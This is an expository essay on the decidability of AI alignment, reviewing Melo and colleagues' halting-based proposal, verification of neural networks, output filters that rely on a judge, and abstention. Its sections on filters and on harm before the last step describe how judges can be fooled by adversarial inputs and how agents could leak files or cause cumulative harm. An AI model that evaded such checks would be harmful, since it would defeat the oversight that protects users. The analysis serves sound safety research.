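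The 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, makes the same main argument as the published version. It describes the time penalty only in words and does not discuss reasoning models or current agent designs. It also mistakenly names the "computability" of the verifier as the way out of a contradiction, where the published version has "non-computability". The published version has a bolder title, but both versions concede that making alignment decidable does not solve the alignment problem.

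### Inputs of a fixed length

If every input has exactly L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. A program can run the system on each one and pass the result to the judge. The system and the judge both halt, so the check finishes and the claim holds.

Checking a halting system's behaviour on every possible input is rarely practical. There are about 10^301 possible inputs of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text. Melo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest aiming for checks of around 2^80 steps. Even if each input took only one step, a check of that size could cover only inputs of up to 80 bits, or ten characters.

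An agent also receives new input at every turn. If it has 50 turns and each tool result has 1,000 bits, the check has to cover 2^50,000 combinations of tool results, a number with more than 15,000 digits. If the agent samples its tokens at random, the check must also cover the possible random draws.

The behaviour of a machine with fixed memory and no outside input during its run is decidable in principle, even if the machine isn't forced to halt. Melo and colleagues reply that their limit replaces an extremely long check with a shorter one. This helps, but the benefit comes from the size of the limit rather than from halting itself.

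### Inputs of any length

The claim fails if inputs can have any length. Let M be any program and w an input for it. A new program takes a number n, runs M on w for n steps, and outputs "harm" if M has halted by then and "fine" otherwise.

A LOOP program can carry out the n steps, so this program's form guarantees that it halts for every n. But it outputs "harm" for some n exactly when M halts on w. A procedure that could determine whether such programs ever output "harm" would therefore solve the halting problem. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) discusses the same result as the question of whether a primitive recursive function ever returns 0.

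Even when a short program always halts, we may not know whether it can ever produce a particular output. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Suppose a program outputs "harm" if its input is an odd perfect number and "fine" otherwise. It only has to test numbers smaller than its input as divisors, so it always halts. But no one has found an odd perfect number or proved that there are none, so no one knows whether the program ever outputs "harm".

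Halting makes some questions easier to answer. We can find out whether an always-halting program returns 5 on input 0 by running it. Matos notes that Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions for this kind of reason. If two always-halting programs disagree on some input, we will eventually find such an input by running both on 0, 1, 2 and so on. With unrestricted programs, one might return an answer while the other keeps running, and we might never learn whether they disagree.

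Matos shows that even a tester with correct answers to every halting question could not always determine whether a primitive recursive function, which always halts, outputs every whole number.

Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out exactly which properties are decidable for any class of always-halting programs that a computer can list. He builds them all from two kinds of condition. The first fixes the first few outputs. The second limits how far down the list one must go to find a program that reproduces the first n outputs, with a limit that grows with n. The program being tested reproduces its own outputs, so the search never has to go past it. Once the limit reaches that program's place in the list, the second condition holds for every larger n, which leaves only finitely many values to check. The program that simulates M shows that "never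 outputs harm" is not decidable for LOOP programs.

### Checking a neural network

A checker can decide whether a ReLU network ever gives a forbidden output, even if the network has infinitely many possible inputs, because it does not have to try them one at a time. Each hidden neuron is either on and passes its sum along, or off and outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly determine whether any allowed input gives a forbidden output.

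For example, the small network from an earlier section computes max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0). Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 10, and we want to know whether the output can exceed 25. There are four cases:

| Neurons that are on | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | y + z − 2x | 20 |
| First only | y − x | 10 |
| Second only | z − x | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The output therefore never exceeds 25. But N neurons can give up to 2^N cases, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10^90.

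*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs an earlier proof that deciding whether a network has a bad input is NP-complete. A bad input can be confirmed quickly once found, but no known fast method always finds one or shows that none exists. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The 2021 version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, traces the difficulty to choosing which neurons are on, rather than to choosing input values.

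These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be easy to check. For example, νTerm used seven hidden neurons for its ranking functions, which gives at most 128 cases to check.

Transformers are harder to analyse because they accept texts of different lengths. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders that read a whole text and answer yes or no. An encoder always halts because it has a fixed number of layers, but no procedure can determine for every encoder whether some text makes it answer "yes", at least for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. The problem becomes decidable if the encoder uses fixed-width numbers, but in some cases it is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve it.

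### All finite systems at once

Gumbau Mezquita argues that Melo and colleagues' claim still fails if AI is restricted to finite machines that halt. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can determine, for every statement in a basic logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures.

A finite structure can record a Turing machine's run as a grid, with one row for each step and one column for each tape cell. A logical formula can require that the first row shows the starting position, each row follows from the one before it, and some row shows a final state. Some finite grid satisfies this formula exactly when the machine halts. A procedure that could always decide whether a finite grid of any size satisfies such a formula would therefore solve the halting problem.

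Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, but adds that it can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. He gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions and a right move in each, though no computer could work through them all. But he doesn't prove his claim that safety rules for self-improving systems need a logical language strong enough to make the check PSPACE-hard.

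A company that runs one system on known hardware doesn't need a guarantee for all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita wants one because an AI might rewrite itself into a system that nobody has checked. He proves that no procedure can always determine whether a change will preserve safety. The company could forbid such changes, recheck the system after each one, or accept only changes that come with a proof. In his view, each of these remedies sacrifices generality, speed or certainty, and he concludes that only narrow AI can have lasting certification. Like the containment argument, this conclusion goes too far because the theorem covers arbitrary changes, and designers can restrict which changes they allow.

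### The output filter

Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that removes the need to verify the model. The system passes the model's output to the judge and returns that output if the judge accepts it. Otherwise, the system returns a default answer that the judge is known to accept.

If the model and the judge both halt, a filter can ensure that every answer it releases has passed the judge, whatever the model's weights or the length of the input. This takes one extra run of the judge per answer, instead of a check of every possible input. For example, a filter that rejects "harm" would work on the program that tests for odd perfect numbers, even though nobody knows whether it would ever have to reject an answer. The filter is the most useful part of the proposal, and it depends on halting because it cannot check an answer that never arrives.

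The guarantee is limited by the quality of the judge. In one of Melo and colleagues' examples, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and the system restricts that estimate to between 0 and 1. The result is always a valid probability, but the network can still give a picture of a dog a 0.99 probability of showing a cat.

Judging whether text is harmful usually takes another learned model, which makes mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the judge misses 2% of those, one answer in 50,000 is harmful and still passes. Someone who searches for inputs that fool the judge can raise this rate. For some problems, a perfect judge is impossible. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, proved that checking an answer can be strictly harder than solving the problem, even with access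 to a correct solution. The problem may have several correct solutions, so an answer that differs from the known one may still be correct.

The default must also be harmless in its context. Braking may be a safe default for a car on an empty road but not for one on a busy motorway. If a program that checks prescriptions returns "no interaction found" whenever the filter rejects its answer, a doctor will mistake the default for a real result. Melo and colleagues assume that an acceptable output exists for every input, which may not be true in an emergency.

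A filter that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several outputs. An agent might make ten payments that are each below the limit but together empty an account, so the judge needs a record of earlier actions. The filter also enforces whatever standard the judge applies, and Melo and colleagues point out that the same method could produce a provably misaligned system.

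### Answering or abstaining

A system that must answer by a deadline can return its best guess, a default or "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues show that for some problems, a system that is never wrong must be able to return "I don't know".

In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second, and the task is to minimize the total treatment time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the answer is to use only the second treatment, for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal, any split of the dose takes the same time.

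The rates may be given as programs that compute them to any required precision, so each problem has many equivalent descriptions. If one description is fixed for each problem, some program answers all of them correctly. But any program that accepts every description and always answers will be wrong on infinitely many of them.

A construction like the one for the halting problem shows why. We can write a description of the two rates that contains a copy of the answering program. The description gives both rates as 1/2, to higher and higher precision, while it runs the program on the description itself. If the program answers that the patient should get some of the first treatment, the description from then on makes the second rate very slightly higher than 1/2. The correct answer is then to use only the second treatment, so the program was wrong. If the program had chosen only the second treatment,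 the description would have raised the first rate instead.

Bastounis and colleagues calculate that, in MATLAB, such a question need be at most about 3,300 characters longer than the program that fails on it. For a language model with billions of weights, a question built this way would take up gigabytes, so the theorem does not explain chatbots' everyday mistakes. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also declines to apply it directly to current models, because they don't reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires.

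A time limit avoids this problem. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system can take a limit in minutes along with the question and, within that time, either give a correct answer with a proof or output "I don't know". To compare the two treatments, it can compute both rates more and more precisely until it finds a difference or runs out of time. If the rates first differ at the seventh decimal place, a short run ends in "I don't know" and a longer one finds the answer. If the rates are equal, the system outputs "I don't know" however long it runs.

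They also prove that the system needs the time limit, because without one it would have to recognise every case in which the rates are equal, which no program can do. An answer of "I don't know" therefore does not show whether more time would help, and neither does the message that a step budget has run out.

Most answers from language models come without a proof, so the choice between answering and abstaining depends on confidence. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining if the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ = 1. The termination contest gives 2 points for a correct "halts" verdict and deducts 32 for a wrong one, which raises the threshold for that verdict to about 94%.

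Many benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers. Ravikumar notes that on a question with four choices, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so these tests favour models that always answer. In a 2025 comparison he cites, further training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining, on average, though the comparison covered only two pairs of models. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on another index he cites, which deducts one point for each wrong answer.

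Ravikumar distinguishes abstaining for lack of knowledge from refusing for safety reasons. A system with a deadline should also report running out of time as a separate outcome, because it is the only one of the three outcomes where trying again with a larger budget is clearly worthwhile.

### Harm before the last step

Computer scientists distinguish safety, meaning that something bad never happens, from termination, meaning that a program eventually finishes. Neither implies the other. A web server can run for years without harming anyone, and an agent that always halts within 50 steps can still send a confidential file to a stranger at step 3.

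A filter on the agent's final report would come too late to stop this, so the judge has to check each action before it takes effect. Melo and colleagues' definition allows such checks, since an output can be a command to a motor or another device.

A step budget can limit harm that accumulates gradually. Melo and colleagues use the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. If each bucket holds 10 litres and the broom may make at most 100 trips, it can bring no more than 1,000 litres. The bound depends on the size of the bucket as well as the number of trips, and a broom that could open a dam could flood the house in one step.

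A program can also cause harm after it has halted. If an agent writes the wrong dose into a patient's record and stops on schedule, the patient may receive that dose the next morning.
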